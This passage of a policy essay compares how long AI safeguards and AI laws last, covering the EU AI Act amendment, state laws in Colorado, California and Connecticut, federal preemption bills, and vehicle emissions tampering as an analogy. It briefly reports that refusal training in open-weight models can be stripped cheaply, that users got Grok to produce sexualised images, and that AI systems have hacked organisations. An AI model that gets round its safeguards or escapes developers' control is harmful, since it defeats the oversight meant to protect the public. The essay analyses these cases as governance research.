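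Critics thought this was a poor reason to weaken a law that had barely begun. EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint analysis by digital rights groups, calls the amendment a rollback of safeguards "before they even apply" and argues that it encourages industry lobbying. ECNL's *AI Omnibus* says the European Commission, which proposed the change, did not properly assess its impact or consult the public. The Commission had also not yet set up the advisory forum the Act provides for. A researcher at Finance Watch told Armangau that someone could be refused a loan because of a biased model and never know.

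The delay will also have effects after December 2027. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a stand-alone high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin has to meet them only if its maker later modifies it substantially. Under the original dates, a company that started selling a program for ranking job applicants in October 2027 would have had to comply from the first day of sale. Now it can sell the same program for years without complying. Many AI products change often, so most of these exemptions may be short, but the delay extends them to products released over an additional 16 months. Systems meant for public authorities have to comply by August 2030 in any case.

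The lack of standards is a good explanation for the delay itself, since they would have been missing even if Europe had no economic rivals. A change of government is a weaker explanation, because the Commission kept the same president after voters elected a new European Parliament in June 2024. Competition seems to have affected how much else the amendment changed. The civil rights group Liberties notes that the Commission presented its whole "simplification" programme as a way to make the EU more economically competitive.

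### What the amendment narrowed and what it added

The EU also loosened a duty that already applied, and missing standards don't explain that change. From 2 February 2025, companies that make or use AI had to ensure that their staff understood it sufficiently. Now they only have to take measures to support staff in learning about it, and they need not guarantee any particular level of understanding. The EU justified this by citing the burden on smaller companies. The stronger duty was modest and lasted 540 days, but its weakening is a clearer case of erosion than the postponement, which removed no protection that people already had.

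The amendment also narrowed the definition of a safety component, which determines whether AI inside a product counts as high-risk. AI that only makes a machine more efficient or convenient is no longer a safety component unless its failure would endanger people or property. Most of the Act's high-risk duties no longer apply directly to machinery. The Commission must instead write equivalent requirements into the separate machinery law by August 2028. If it does so on time and in full, little protection will be lost.

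Lawmakers rejected some of the Commission's proposals. A company can decide that its system is not high-risk even though it is used in a high-risk field. The Commission wanted to stop requiring companies to list such systems in a public database, but Parliament and the member states kept the requirement. However, EDRi's *AI Omnibus deal* points out that companies will have to provide less information, which makes it harder for outsiders to spot a wrong classification.

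The amendment also made the law stricter by banning, from 2 December 2026, AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of people without their consent. *EU adopts the AI Omnibus*, by the consumer organisation BEUC, describes the ban as an overdue response to a scandal in which people used xAI's Grok to make thousands of sexualised images of women and children. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Omnibus* agrees that the harm is severe but warns that the ban should not distract from the delays and loopholes in the same deal.

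The ban makes technical safeguards compulsory. It covers systems built to produce such images and any system that can foreseeably and repeatedly produce them and lacks reasonable and adequate protection. The regulation lists refusal training, filters and abuse detection as examples of protection. It measures their adequacy against the state of the art, so the legal minimum should rise as safeguards improve, without a new vote. A provider must also respond when people get past its safeguards. Providers have to allow for foreseeable ways around a safeguard that need no "significant technical modification". For open-weight models, the text leaves it unclear whether a few dollars' worth of further training counts as significant.

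The EU also gave a larger enforcement role to its AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The office now has sole responsibility for most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and for AI inside the largest online platforms and search engines. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) compares the office's powers to those of competition regulators. The office can inspect companies, demand information and impose repeated penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover while a breach continues. A company with an average daily turnover of €100 million could owe up to €5 million a day.

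The duties that the amendment postponed mostly concern uses such as hiring and lending. The duties for developers of general-purpose models, including those on the most serious risks, stayed on schedule. CCIA, a lobby group whose members include Amazon, Apple and Google, had wanted the Commission to raise the computing-power threshold above which a model counts as a systemic risk, and complained that the proposal did not change it. If commercial pressure alone had shaped the amendment, the largest developers would probably have got more of what they asked for.

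### Rules without an enforcer

A law can take effect before anyone can fully enforce it. The EU AI Act's duties for developers of general-purpose AI models began in August 2025, but the AI Office's enforcement powers started only in August 2026, as planned. During that year, a developer that ignored its duties risked harm to its reputation and trouble later, but the office could not fine it.

Member states that had agreed to the Act failed to name the authorities it needed, and the Commission then cited their lateness as a reason to postpone it. A government that dislikes a law it has accepted can therefore weaken it by doing nothing, at little political risk. There is no evidence that any member state did this deliberately. Ordinary administrative slowness is enough to explain the delay, and it would happen without any race for AI. But the delay has the same effect whether or not it is deliberate,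 so a legislature that wants its deadlines to hold has to check well in advance that preparations are on schedule.

### How Colorado rewrote its law

Colorado passed a broad AI law in May 2024. It required companies that develop or use AI for decisions about jobs, education, housing and health care to take reasonable care against discrimination. The law was due to start on 1 February 2026, but in August 2025 legislators delayed it to 30 June 2026. In April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI sued to stop it. On 14 May, 47 days before the law was due to start, Colorado repealed and replaced it, as LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026) reports. The replacement takes effect on 1 January 2027.

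Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, describes the new law as narrower but still substantial. It covers AI that uses personal data to make predictions or recommendations that materially influence important decisions. Developers must document their systems' intended uses and known limitations, and businesses must tell people when AI has affected a decision about them. PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) argues that the new law is better because it focuses on what AI systems do to people rather than on the technology. That argument may be premature, because the new law hasn't taken effect. If it does, it would protect people better than the broader law, which never took effect.

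Mills reported in October that enforcement of Colorado's AI law was suspended because of xAI's lawsuit, which made the January date uncertain. The state's attorney general published draft rules explaining the law on 11 August, less than five months before companies would have to follow them. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports that technology, banking and other business groups urged him to reconsider the draft, partly because the time was so short.

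Colorado had the same governor throughout, so a change of state government can't explain why the law was rewritten. Unreadiness and business pressure are hard to separate as causes, because the businesses that say they need more time would also rather not comply. Competition between states may have contributed. When he signed the original law, Governor Jared Polis said he was concerned about its effect on the state's technology industry and asked legislators to improve it before it took effect.

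### California and Connecticut add duties

On 29 September 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest AI models to assess their safety, hire independent auditors and build in a way to shut the models down. OpenAI, Google and Meta had opposed the bill. Newsom objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones could be just as dangerous. He also stressed how many leading AI companies were based in the state. This second point concerns keeping the industry in California, but people outside his office can't tell how much it influenced his decision. The veto suggests that competition can stop a bill from becoming law, which is different from eroding a law already in force.

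Exactly a year later, Newsom signed SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. It requires developers of the most advanced models to publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents. It does not require an audit or a way to shut a model down, and companies still revise their frameworks without announcing every change.

California then restored some of what SB 1047 had contained. In 2026 it passed SB 813, which Mills says made it the first state to certify independent organisations to verify companies' safety claims. On 18 September Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend further measures. Mills expects these to include outside evaluators and a duty to report incidents in which developers lose control of a model, following reports of AI systems hacking other organisations. Newsom was moving towards parts of a bill he had vetoed two years earlier, even as the companies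 in his state were competing harder than ever. Public incidents seem to have made this shift politically possible.

Connecticut's AI law, signed on 2 June 2026, began to apply four months later, on 1 October. The EU first allowed 24 months for stand-alone high-risk systems and now allows 40. Connecticut employers can no longer defend themselves against a discrimination claim by pointing out that an automated system made the decision, and they must disclose whether AI contributed to large layoffs. Other duties, including those for companion chatbots, start in 2027. Duties that need no technical standards can start sooner, which gives opponents less time to argue for a delay.

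### Attempts to override the states

Congress can override any of these state laws by passing a valid federal law that conflicts with it. Developers have asked for such a law. Abiri reports that, in submissions to the White House in March 2025, OpenAI warned that state rules could harm American competitiveness and national security, and Google asked for a federal law to override state rules on the most advanced models.

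| Date | Proposal | What it offered at federal level |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | The House of Representatives voted for a ten-year ban on state AI regulation | No new safety duties |
| June 2026 | A draft House bill would ban state laws on the development of AI models for three years | Audits of leading developers twice a year, and duties to address and disclose catastrophic risks |
| September 2026 | A draft Senate bill would override state AI laws | A duty of care for AI companies, and government power to block unsafe models |
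| October 2026 | A bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress would override some state laws | Power to block a model after showing a court an imminent catastrophic risk |

The Senate removed the ten-year ban by 99 votes to 1. The June draft came from a Republican, Jay Obernolte, and a Democrat, Lori Trahan, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported that House Democrats rejected it within hours. A safety group said it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described the September draft. According to Mills, there was still no federal AI law in early October.

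Politico made Anthropic's AI safety bill public on 16 October. The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) that safety advocates considered it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. For example, it would not have required outside evaluators to have a licence. Anthropic said the bill's wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. Anthropic had publicly supported mandatory testing, but its support for regulation in general was a poor guide to how strong a law it would propose.

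The president can't remove state AI laws without a court or Congress, but he has tried to discourage states from passing them. In December 2025 he signed an order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Six months later, states were increasingly passing them anyway, according to the Associated Press's *Trump tried to block state AI regulations. Some are forging ahead* (2026). Another federal proposal, in July 2026, singled out Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, which the state had already repealed, according to Sequeira's *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (2026).

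Competition with China is central to the public case for overriding state AI laws. But companies would want override even if China had no AI industry, because following one set of rules is cheaper than following many. Override would not always reduce protection. The September draft would give the federal government a power to block dangerous models that SB 53 doesn't give California. But it would also put most of the protection in one law, which a later Congress could weaken with a single vote, whereas today an opponent of AI regulation has to win in each state separately.

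### Do countries deregulate because their rivals do?

Abiri argues that these events are part of a worldwide pattern. Governments fear that a rival will dominate AI, so they remove safety rules that might slow their own companies, and the rival does the same. Each country becomes less safe, a result he calls mutually assured deregulation. Amnesty International's *EU* also calls the European amendment part of a worrying global trend.

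An example with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Suppose that dropping a safety law gives a country 3 points through faster development, but takes 2 points from every country, itself included, because dangerous AI crosses borders. If two countries both keep their laws, each scores 0. If only one drops its law, it scores 3 − 2 = 1 and its rival scores −2. If both drop their laws, each scores 3 − 4 = −1. Each country does better by dropping its law, whatever the other does, but if both drop their laws, both end up worse off than if they had kept them.

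But Abiri mainly argues that the 3-point advantage is too high. He says deregulation makes strategic sense only if a lead in AI lasts, safety rules slow development a lot, and faster development makes a country more secure. He rejects all three assumptions. If the true advantage is 1 point, a country that drops its law loses a point overall (1 − 2), so it should keep the law whatever its rival does. Governments that deregulate would then be making a mistake, and good arguments might be enough to stop them. If the advantage really is 3 points, stopping them would require an agreement that each side could verify.

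His evidence on how long leads last is fairly strong. The performance gap he cites between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months, which fits with how quickly open-weight models follow closed ones. But a short lead can still be valuable, as it was to the defenders who had early access to Mythos Preview. His evidence that rules don't slow companies down is weaker, since much of it comes from environmental regulation. Cleaner cars took years to develop, and a delay of a few months mattered less to carmakers than it does to AI companies.

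Abiri's Chinese example is also less clear than his American ones. In July 2023 China issued rules on generative AI that were milder than its earlier draft. China dropped a requirement for every service to get a licence in advance, and an accuracy requirement that companies could not realistically have met. Abiri cites a Reuters report that the government wanted to support the industry. But China kept its security assessments, algorithm register and strict content controls. Abiri acknowledges that outsiders have to infer the government's motives from public statements, because its deliberations are secret.

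He has shown that politicians and companies constantly use rivalry as an argument against regulation, but not that the argument usually decides the outcome. If it did, oversight should have shrunk in 2026, when the race was at its most intense. Instead, Washington arranged to test more models before release, the EU gave its AI Office more power, and California and Connecticut passed new laws. Rivalry seems more like a constant pressure that governments can resist when incidents frighten the public, and that governments already opposed to regulation can use to justify their decisions.

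### How a weak law can lower safety

A law that has been narrowed may protect people less than no law at all. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows how a weak law can do this, using a model with two companies. A general-purpose developer builds an AI model and gives it some level of safety. A specialist, such as a firm that turns the AI model into a tool for doctors, can then raise that level before selling the product. Safer products bring in more revenue, which the two companies share.

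In the simplest version, the companies share revenue equally and revenue equals the final level of safety. Each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds:

company's profit = ½ × final safety − (safety it adds)²

The formulas in the paper then give the following result.

1. Without a law, each company adds 0.25, because beyond that point more safety costs it more than its half of the extra revenue. The final level is 0.5, and each company earns 0.1875.
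2. A law now requires the specialist's product to reach 0.4. If the developer adds nothing, the specialist has to supply all 0.4 at a cost of 0.16. Its half of the revenue is 0.2, so it still makes a small profit and complies.
3. The developer therefore earns 0.2 without spending anything, which is more than the 0.1875 it earned before. It stops investing in safety.
4. The final level of safety is 0.4, down from 0.5.

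The law has guaranteed the developer that someone else will make the product acceptable. With these numbers, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 lowers safety, by up to about a quarter. A minimum below 0.375 changes nothing, because the developer would earn more by investing as before than by relying on it. A minimum of 0.5 or more cannot lower safety, because it requires at least as much safety as the companies would have provided without it.

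Laufer and colleagues prove that in every version of this game where costs rise with the square of the safety added and the two companies share the revenue, some weak minimum safety requirement backfires. That requirement applies only to the specialist and is slightly below the level of safety the market already provides. They also solved nearly 50,000 numerical versions in which the companies chose both the product's performance and its safety, and found the same effect.

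Minimum safety levels for both companies can make everyone better off. If the law requires the developer to reach a level of 0.5 and the specialist to raise it to 1, safety doubles and each company's profit rises from 0.1875 to 0.25. A promise between the companies would not achieve this. Once the developer had added its 0.5, the specialist would break the promise because it could earn 0.3125 by adding only 0.25 more. A law prevents the specialist from doing less than it agreed to, so the companies have a selfish reason to ask for one.

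The model has only one developer, so it leaves out the competition between developers that drives the race models. Its result also depends on its structure, since a binding minimum raises safety in Tsoy's model, where firms that buy AI compete with one another. Real laws rarely set a level of safety. SB 53, for example, requires companies to publish and report information, and someone else's disclosure doesn't let a developer relax its own efforts.

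The model still helps in judging which parts of a law matter most. By postponing the high-risk duties, the EU has mainly relieved specialists while keeping its duties on general-purpose developers, so it has avoided the arrangement that backfires, in which the rules fall mainly on specialists. The June draft in the House carried more risk. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* reports that it would have barred states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models". States could still have regulated how businesses used AI, and developers would have faced federal audits and risk duties. If Congress had then weakened those federal duties under pressure from industry, the remaining state laws would have fallen mainly on specialists, and developers would have had less reason to make their models safe.

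## Comparing the speeds on one scale

Researchers measure the removal of refusal training in training steps and dollars, the open-weight lag in months, and the life of a law in years. Converting these measures to time until failure puts the cases on one scale, although the conversion suits some better than others.

### Defining failure first

Anyone making this comparison has to decide what counts as failure before looking at the dates. Anthropic's pause commitment lasted 13 months if its first loosening counts and about 29 if only its removal does, so a definition chosen afterwards can more than double its apparent life. The comparison below uses these definitions:

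- Refusal training has failed when someone with modest skills and a few hundred dollars can get the model to answer most harmful requests.
- A restriction on access has failed when anyone can download a model of about the same ability.
- A company commitment has failed when the company removes its central promise or acts against it.
- A law has failed when a duty that already applied stops applying or becomes clearly weaker.

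A filter that an expert bypasses after weeks of work has not failed by this standard, and neither has a law that gains a minor exemption.

It also helps to split each lifetime into two parts:

time to failure = wait for someone willing and able to remove the measure + time that person needs

Revoking Biden's 2023 executive order took one signature, but the order lasted 448 days, until a president who wanted to revoke it took office. Removing the refusal training from an open-weight model takes minutes or hours of computing, and there is hardly any wait because anyone can download the weights and some people will want to remove it. The order was, if anything, easier to undo than the training, but it lasted longer because far fewer people had the power to undo it.

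### Counting the measures that survived

Many measures are still standing when someone counts them. Suppose a researcher follows six measures that started at different times.

| Measure | Months observed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | Failed |
| B | 10 | Still standing |
| C | 12 | Failed |
| D | 18 | Failed |
| E | 24 | Still standing |
| F | 38 | Still standing |

It is tempting to average the three failures, which gives a lifetime of 12 months. But this ignores the 72 months in which B, E and F could have failed and didn't. Pretending that they failed on the last day of observation gives 18 months, which is also too short. If the risk of failure is the same every month, the right estimate divides all the months observed by the number of failures:

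(6 + 10 + 12 + 18 + 24 + 38) / 3 = 36 months

Dropping the survivors therefore makes the measures look a third as durable as they are.

The risk of failure may not be constant. The Kaplan–Meier method, which medical researchers use to study how long patients live, doesn't assume that it is. It calculates the share of measures that survive each date when one fails.

1. At month 6, five of the six measures survive, or 83%.
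2. B leaves the count at month 10 because nobody has observed it for longer. At month 12, three of the remaining four survive, so the share falls to 83% × 3/4, or about 62%.
3. At month 18, two of the remaining three survive, and the share falls to about 42%.

The share drops below half at month 18, so the median lifetime is 18 months. The median of the failures alone is 12.

Neither method can handle a law that a legislature postpones before it starts, so such laws need a separate entry.

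### The AI cases side by side

The table gives the position on 5 December 2026.

| Measure | Start | First major loss | Time to failure | Main cause | Cost to undo | Can it be restored? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training in an open-weight model | Day the weights come out | Same day | Minutes to hours of training | Deliberate removal | Under $200 for one large 2023 model | Not in copies people already have |
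| Restricted access to Mythos-level hacking ability | 7 April 2026 | 28 August 2026 | 143 days | Competition | Training a rival model | No |
| xAI's limit on lying | August 2025 | August 2025 | 1 week | Release of a new product | A company decision | Yes, for later models |
| Anthropic's pause commitment | September 2023 | February 2026 | About 29 months | Competition | Board approval and some reputation | Yes, for later models |
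| US executive order on AI | 30 October 2023 | 20 January 2025 | Under 15 months | Change of government | One signature | Yes, by a new order |
| EU duty to ensure that staff understand AI | 2 February 2025 | 27 July 2026 | Under 18 months | Burden on business | EU legislation | Yes, by new legislation |
| EU high-risk duties | Due 2 August 2026 | Postponed 27 July 2026 | Never applied | Missing standards | EU legislation | Partly, since some older products stay exempt |
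| Colorado's 2024 AI law | Due 1 February 2026 | Repealed 14 May 2026 | Never applied | Business pressure and unreadiness | State legislation | Yes, by new legislation |
| EU bans on the most harmful uses | February 2025 | None | 22 months so far | – | EU legislation | – |
| EU duties on general-purpose models | August 2025 | None | 16 months so far | – | EU legislation | – |
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | None | 11 months so far | – | State or federal legislation | – |
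| Anthropic's filters against weapons questions | By December 2025 | None known | At least 10 months | – | A company decision, or expert effort to bypass them | Yes, for all users at once |

Some entries depend on a judgement about when a restriction ended. The restriction on Mythos-level hacking lasted at least 192 days if it ends only when an open-weight model matches Mythos's test score. xAI's limit formally remained in place for about ten months after the company released a model that exceeded it. Anthropic's filters were running in December 2025, and the company was still looking for weaknesses in them in October 2026, so they lasted at least ten months.

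The two laws that never applied can still be timed by how long their original start dates lasted. The EU kept its original date for high-risk duties for just under two years after the AI Act came into force, and Colorado kept its first start date for about 15 months after its law passed.

Five of the government measures took effect. Two of them, the executive order and the EU's staff duty, failed after an average of about 16 months. The other three are still in effect, and including them gives two failures in 81 months of observation, or one every 41 months. That makes the estimated time to failure two and a half times as long, but the estimate still rests on only five measures.

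### How the cases got into the table

The measures in the table are not a random sample. Journalists and researchers write about a measure when it breaks or when people fight over it, so the table includes few that survived without controversy. With older policies, the bias can favour survivors instead. In an interview published by the Niskanen Center, an American think tank, the political scientist Eric Patashnik said people think government programmes are immortal because they look at Social Security and not at the dull programmes that ended. AI policy is too new to have such long-lived examples. The oldest measure in the table dates from September 2023, so none could have lasted much more than three years.

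Several rows also share a cause. Four come from the EU AI Act, and a single amendment weakened or postponed two of them on the same day, so statistically they are closer to one failure than two. Three other rows concern the products or promises of Anthropic, an unusual company that can't represent the industry.

Most of the figures for refusal training come from researchers who were trying to break it, and there are no comparable experiments on executive orders. The table also leaves out hidden losses, so if a company had quietly loosened a filter in 2025, the change would probably not appear.

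A larger table would not necessarily fix this. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* compares six governance arrangements and has a similar problem. The arrangements for the most capable AI systems also tend to be the newest and weakest, so the comparison can't separate the effect of capability from the effect of poor design. In the AI cases, the measures that failed fastest were also the ones that the most people could undo, or that one company could undo alone. That may explain why they failed so quickly better than whether they were technical.

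### How long ordinary laws last

Political scientists have studied how long laws survive in fields much older than AI. Maltzman and Shipan (2008), in *Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law*, asked why Congress amends some significant laws soon after passing them and leaves others alone. They found that laws passed by a strong, unified coalition lasted longer than laws passed by a diverse one. In a later project, they also found that Congress amends laws sooner if they were passed under divided government, when different parties control the presidency and part of Congress. This may be surprising, since a compromise gives both parties a stake in the result.

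If this pattern holds outside Congress, the EU AI Act was a good candidate for early amendment, because it was a compromise between the European Parliament and 27 national governments. But amendment is a much looser standard than failure, since Maltzman and Shipan count changes that strengthen a law as well as those that weaken it. By their standard, the EU's 2026 amendment ended the original bargain both where it delayed duties and where it added a ban.

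Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell tracked spending programmes instead of statutes, covering all 2,059 federal programmes that Congress created between 1971 and 2003, according to UChicago News' *Harris School professors study the lifespan of legislation*. Programmes were often cut, altered or eliminated, and more often after control of Congress changed parties. Patashnik, summarising the findings for the Niskanen Center, said a programme has a 4% to 5% chance of changing or ending in each of its first ten years, when it is most vulnerable.

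At that rate, between 60% and 66% of programmes would last ten years unchanged (0.95¹⁰ and 0.96¹⁰). Only 5% or 6% would change or end within 15 months, which is how long Biden's order lasted before Trump revoked it. The five government measures in the AI table had two failures in just under seven years of combined life, or about 30 per 100 years. That is more than six times the rate for federal programmes.

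Most of that difference could come from the choice of cases. Adding ten AI laws that had each stood for a year without attracting attention would cut the rate from 30 to 12. Executive orders are also more fragile than statutes, though less fragile than their reputation suggests, since about three quarters have never been revoked. Presidents are less likely to revoke orders that immediately move money, property or staff, because those changes are hard to reverse. Biden's AI order relied heavily on continuing duties, such as reporting test results, which a successor could end at once.

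Some statutes barely change. In *Interpreting an Unamendable Text*, Merrill (2018) names the Sherman Antitrust Act and the Administrative Procedure Act as laws that have become very hard to amend, and argues that political polarisation is making the problem worse. The same deadlock might protect a federal AI statute from amendment once it passed, though it is also a reason Congress hasn't passed one.

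A law can stay in force while losing important parts. Scheffler (2024) examines what he calls the "ghosts" of the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 US health law. Congress or the courts repealed or reduced several of its most consequential provisions, some before they took effect. Someone who recorded only whether each law was in force would miss both these losses and the EU AI Act's postponed duties.

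A policy that has lasted might have been adopted later even if the original law had failed. Since 1900, voters in American states have narrowly approved some policies and narrowly rejected others. A century later, just under 80% of the approved policies were in place, but so were just under 40% of the rejected ones, because the states had adopted them afterwards. Narrow approval therefore raised the chance that a policy was in place by about 40 percentage points. Similarly, some developers would have built safeguards such as filters without any rule requiring them.

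### Emission controls on cars and trucks

Vehicle emissions controls have a much longer history than AI safeguards, and the industry has seen safeguards removed, tests rigged and rules weakened. The US Clean Air Act requires the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to limit vehicle pollution. Manufacturers meet the limits with filters, catalysts and engine software, which the Act forbids anyone to disable. These controls work well when they are left in place. EPA's *Tampered Diesel Pickup Trucks* (2020) reports that a modern diesel pickup emits 0.2 grams of nitrogen oxides per mile, about a fiftieth of what was standard in the 1980s, although engines have more than doubled in power.

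Individual controls have often failed quickly. GAO's *Better Enforcement of Car Emission Standards* (1979), a report by Congress's auditors, cites an EPA estimate that about 80% of the country's 100 million vehicles exceeded emission limits. About half of all cars exceeded them within a year of manufacture, so the median time to failure was roughly one year. Poor maintenance and infrequent inspections explained most of this. Owners' neglect eroded these safeguards without any attack or pressure from competitors.

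Some owners did disable the controls on purpose. Inspectors for EPA's *Motor Vehicle Tampering Survey-1979* (1980) found clear tampering in 18% of 2,499 vehicles. A later survey found it in 22% of 4,426 vehicles, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Smog Control Abuse Cited* (1985). In both surveys, a larger group showed signs of possible tampering that inspectors couldn't confirm.

The best figures on diesel trucks come from EPA's 2020 report. EPA used sales records from 26 companies that dealt in devices and software for disabling emissions controls, and assumed that each product went into one truck. It concluded that owners had completely removed the controls from more than 550,000 diesel pickups over about a decade, or roughly 15% of those certified with controls. EPA stresses that this covers only the sales it investigated and isn't a national estimate. In a podcast, EPA (2023) relayed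 one enforcement employee's estimate that the share could be as high as 40% of all diesel trucks once other vehicles, partial tampering and undiscovered sellers are included.

Even the 15% leaves out some failures that hadn't happened yet. The owner of a truck sold in 2019 had had only a year to tamper with it, compared with ten years for a truck sold in 2010, so the eventual share for newer trucks could be higher.

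The percentage is also a poor guide to lost protection. EPA calculated that the tampering added as much nitrogen oxide pollution as more than 9 million extra trucks with working controls. The 550,000 tampered pickups were about 15% of the certified fleet, which implies a fleet of about 3.7 million. Tampering therefore more than tripled the fleet's emissions of nitrogen oxides, even though about 85% of the trucks still had working controls. The percentage is an even worse guide for AI safeguards on dangerous knowledge, since one model with its safeguards removed can serve many people.

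Owners tampered with emissions controls to avoid maintenance, gain power or save fuel. The controls were in effect a safety tax on owners, while most of the benefit went to the people who breathed the air. An individual who tampered risked a civil penalty of up to $4,819, but federal investigators mainly pursued the makers and sellers of tampering equipment, so most owners were unlikely to be penalized.

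Volkswagen rigged its emissions tests. According to CBS News' *Justice Dept. kills cases cracking down on auto emissions cheating*, the company pleaded guilty in 2017 and paid a $2.8 billion criminal fine, plus $1.5 billion to settle civil claims. The emissions rule remained law throughout, but it provided less protection than regulators thought.

Enforcement weakened in January 2026, when the Justice Department ordered prosecutors to drop criminal cases over the sale of devices that defeat emission controls. CBS News reported that the order could affect more than a dozen pending cases and more than 20 investigations. Tampering with emission controls remained illegal, but officials had adopted a legal theory, rejected by EPA's career lawyers, that it is only a civil offence. Competition doesn't explain the change well, and neither does the party in power on its own, since EPA had made these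 devices an enforcement priority during Trump's first term.

A month later, EPA's *Rescission of the Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding* (2026) withdrew a 2009 finding that had allowed the agency to limit greenhouse gases from vehicles, and repealed every standard that depended on it. The finding had lasted about 16 years. The repeal may not be permanent, because it was expected to face a challenge that would probably reach the Supreme Court, according to JD Supra's *EPA Repeals Vehicle Greenhouse Gas Standards and the Underlying Endangerment Finding* (2026).

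Courts can also stop a government from abandoning a rule. In June 2026, a federal appeals court refused to let the administration revoke a Biden-era rule on soot (King, 2026, *DC Circuit rebuffs Trump bid to revoke Biden soot rule*). The court rejected the argument by industry groups and Republican-led states that EPA lacked the power to issue the rule. Biden's AI order had no comparable protection.

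On this evidence, the rules far outlasted the devices on many individual vehicles. But manufacturers kept fitting the devices for as long as the rules lasted, so every new truck arrived with working controls, even if its owner had removed them from the previous one. A rule can therefore preserve a safeguard across an industry even when individual copies keep failing.

### Safeguards and rules that depend on each other

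Modern diesel trucks need diesel exhaust fluid, which helps remove nitrogen oxides from the exhaust. If the tank runs dry or the system breaks, software slows the engine until someone fixes the problem. Drivers have reason to dislike this, and their employers buy the trucks, so manufacturers have a commercial reason to weaken the restriction.

In July 2026, after EPA issued new guidance, Mack and Volvo expanded software updates that give owners more time before the slowdown begins (Heavy Duty Trucking, *Mack, Volvo Expand DEF Derate Software Updates*, 2026). This is good evidence that the rule had been keeping the stricter version in place, but it doesn't show that every loosening is harmful. Wolfe (2026), in *EPA finally unveils relaxed NOx rule*, calls the slowdown "troublesome", and a safeguard that disables a truck because of a small fault gives its owner a reason to remove the whole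 system.

Earlier in July, EPA had proposed to end the slowdown requirement altogether and drop a planned extension of the warranty on emission controls, while keeping the numerical limit on nitrogen oxides. Environmental Defense Fund, NRDC and others argue in *Comments on Proposed Rule, Amendments and Nonconformance Penalties for Model Year 2027* (2026) that the limit would then mean little, because a diesel vehicle without the fluid can emit up to 100 times as much. They estimate that if 2% of heavy vehicles ran without it, total emissions from such vehicles between 2027 and 2055 could rise by as much as 38%. These groups are campaigning against the proposal, and the 2% is an assumption about how drivers would behave. EPA had not issued a final rule by 16 November, according to Clark's *What fleets need to know about EPA's proposed 2027 NOx rule changes* (2026).

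A rule is easier to keep in force when compliance is cheap. Suppose a new law costs a company $10 million upfront and $200,000 a year after that. Repealing it before the compliance deadline saves the company over $10 million, while repealing it a year later saves only the $200,000 a year. A company that has already paid may even want the law to stay so that new rivals have to pay too. Opponents therefore have the most to gain from repeal just before a law takes effect. The EU and Colorado both changed their AI laws at that point, and the EPA's proposal came months before the 2027 truck standards were due.

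Expectations can strengthen this effect. Maltzman and Shipan point out that firms decide whether to invest in compliance partly by estimating how long a law will last. Firms that expect a repeal put off investing, and their lack of preparation becomes an argument for delaying the law. Each postponement gives them more reason to wait for another. A government that keeps its first deadline makes the next one more believable.

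A rule also needs a way to check compliance. In 1979, GAO's auditors thought annual inspections could find and correct many faulty emission controls, but inspectors needed a quick test. A law requiring AI developers to protect against misuse is hard to enforce if nobody can easily measure the protection. A reliable public test that developers couldn't game would help the law survive the complaint that compliance is a matter of opinion.

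EPA's repeal of its greenhouse gas limits seems to fit this account, since it kept the limits on traditional pollutants, which manufacturers already had proven equipment to meet. But EPA said the Clean Air Act doesn't authorise it to regulate greenhouse gases from new vehicles, and that reason is enough by itself to explain the repeal. Anthropic's decision to drop its costly pause but keep its cheap filters is somewhat better evidence, although the company also had other reasons.

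### Whether the two can be ranked

If safeguards and rules support each other, it may make no sense to ask which lasts longer. An example with invented numbers shows how serious this objection is.

Suppose a legislature repeals a rule at an average rate of 10% a year. Companies abandon the safeguard it requires at a rate of 2% a year while the rule is in force and 50% a year after repeal. The average lifetimes are then as follows.

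1. With no rule at all, the safeguard lasts 1/0.5, or 2 years.
2. With a permanent rule, it lasts 1/0.02, or 50 years.
3. With the actual rule, the first loss of either kind comes after 1/(0.10 + 0.02), or about 8.3 years. In five cases out of six (0.10/0.12), that loss is the repeal, and the safeguard then lasts another 2 years. Its average lifetime is 8.3 + 5/6 × 2, or 10 years.

The safeguard and the rule both last 10 years on average, but four fifths of the safeguard's 10 years came from the rule. Comparing only their dates would hide this and suggest that safeguards are more durable than rules, because the safeguard outlives the rule in five cases out of six.

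Because of this objection, we can't rank a safeguard and a rule by their raw lifetimes when the two are linked. We can still make a narrower comparison between how long the safeguard lasts without the rule and how long it lasts with it. In the example, it lasts 2 years without the rule and 50 years with it. Those figures are more useful to a legislator than the raw lifetimes, which misleadingly tie at 10 years.

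Some safeguards hardly depend on rules. A developer's policy doesn't bind a stranger who has downloaded its model, and current laws do little to stop that person from training the model further in private. Refusal training in open-weight models fails within hours whether or not the developer is under a strict rule, so it can be ranked below every law in the table that took effect. A law against publishing the weights would change this result by keeping the model closed, but it wouldn't make the training harder to remove.

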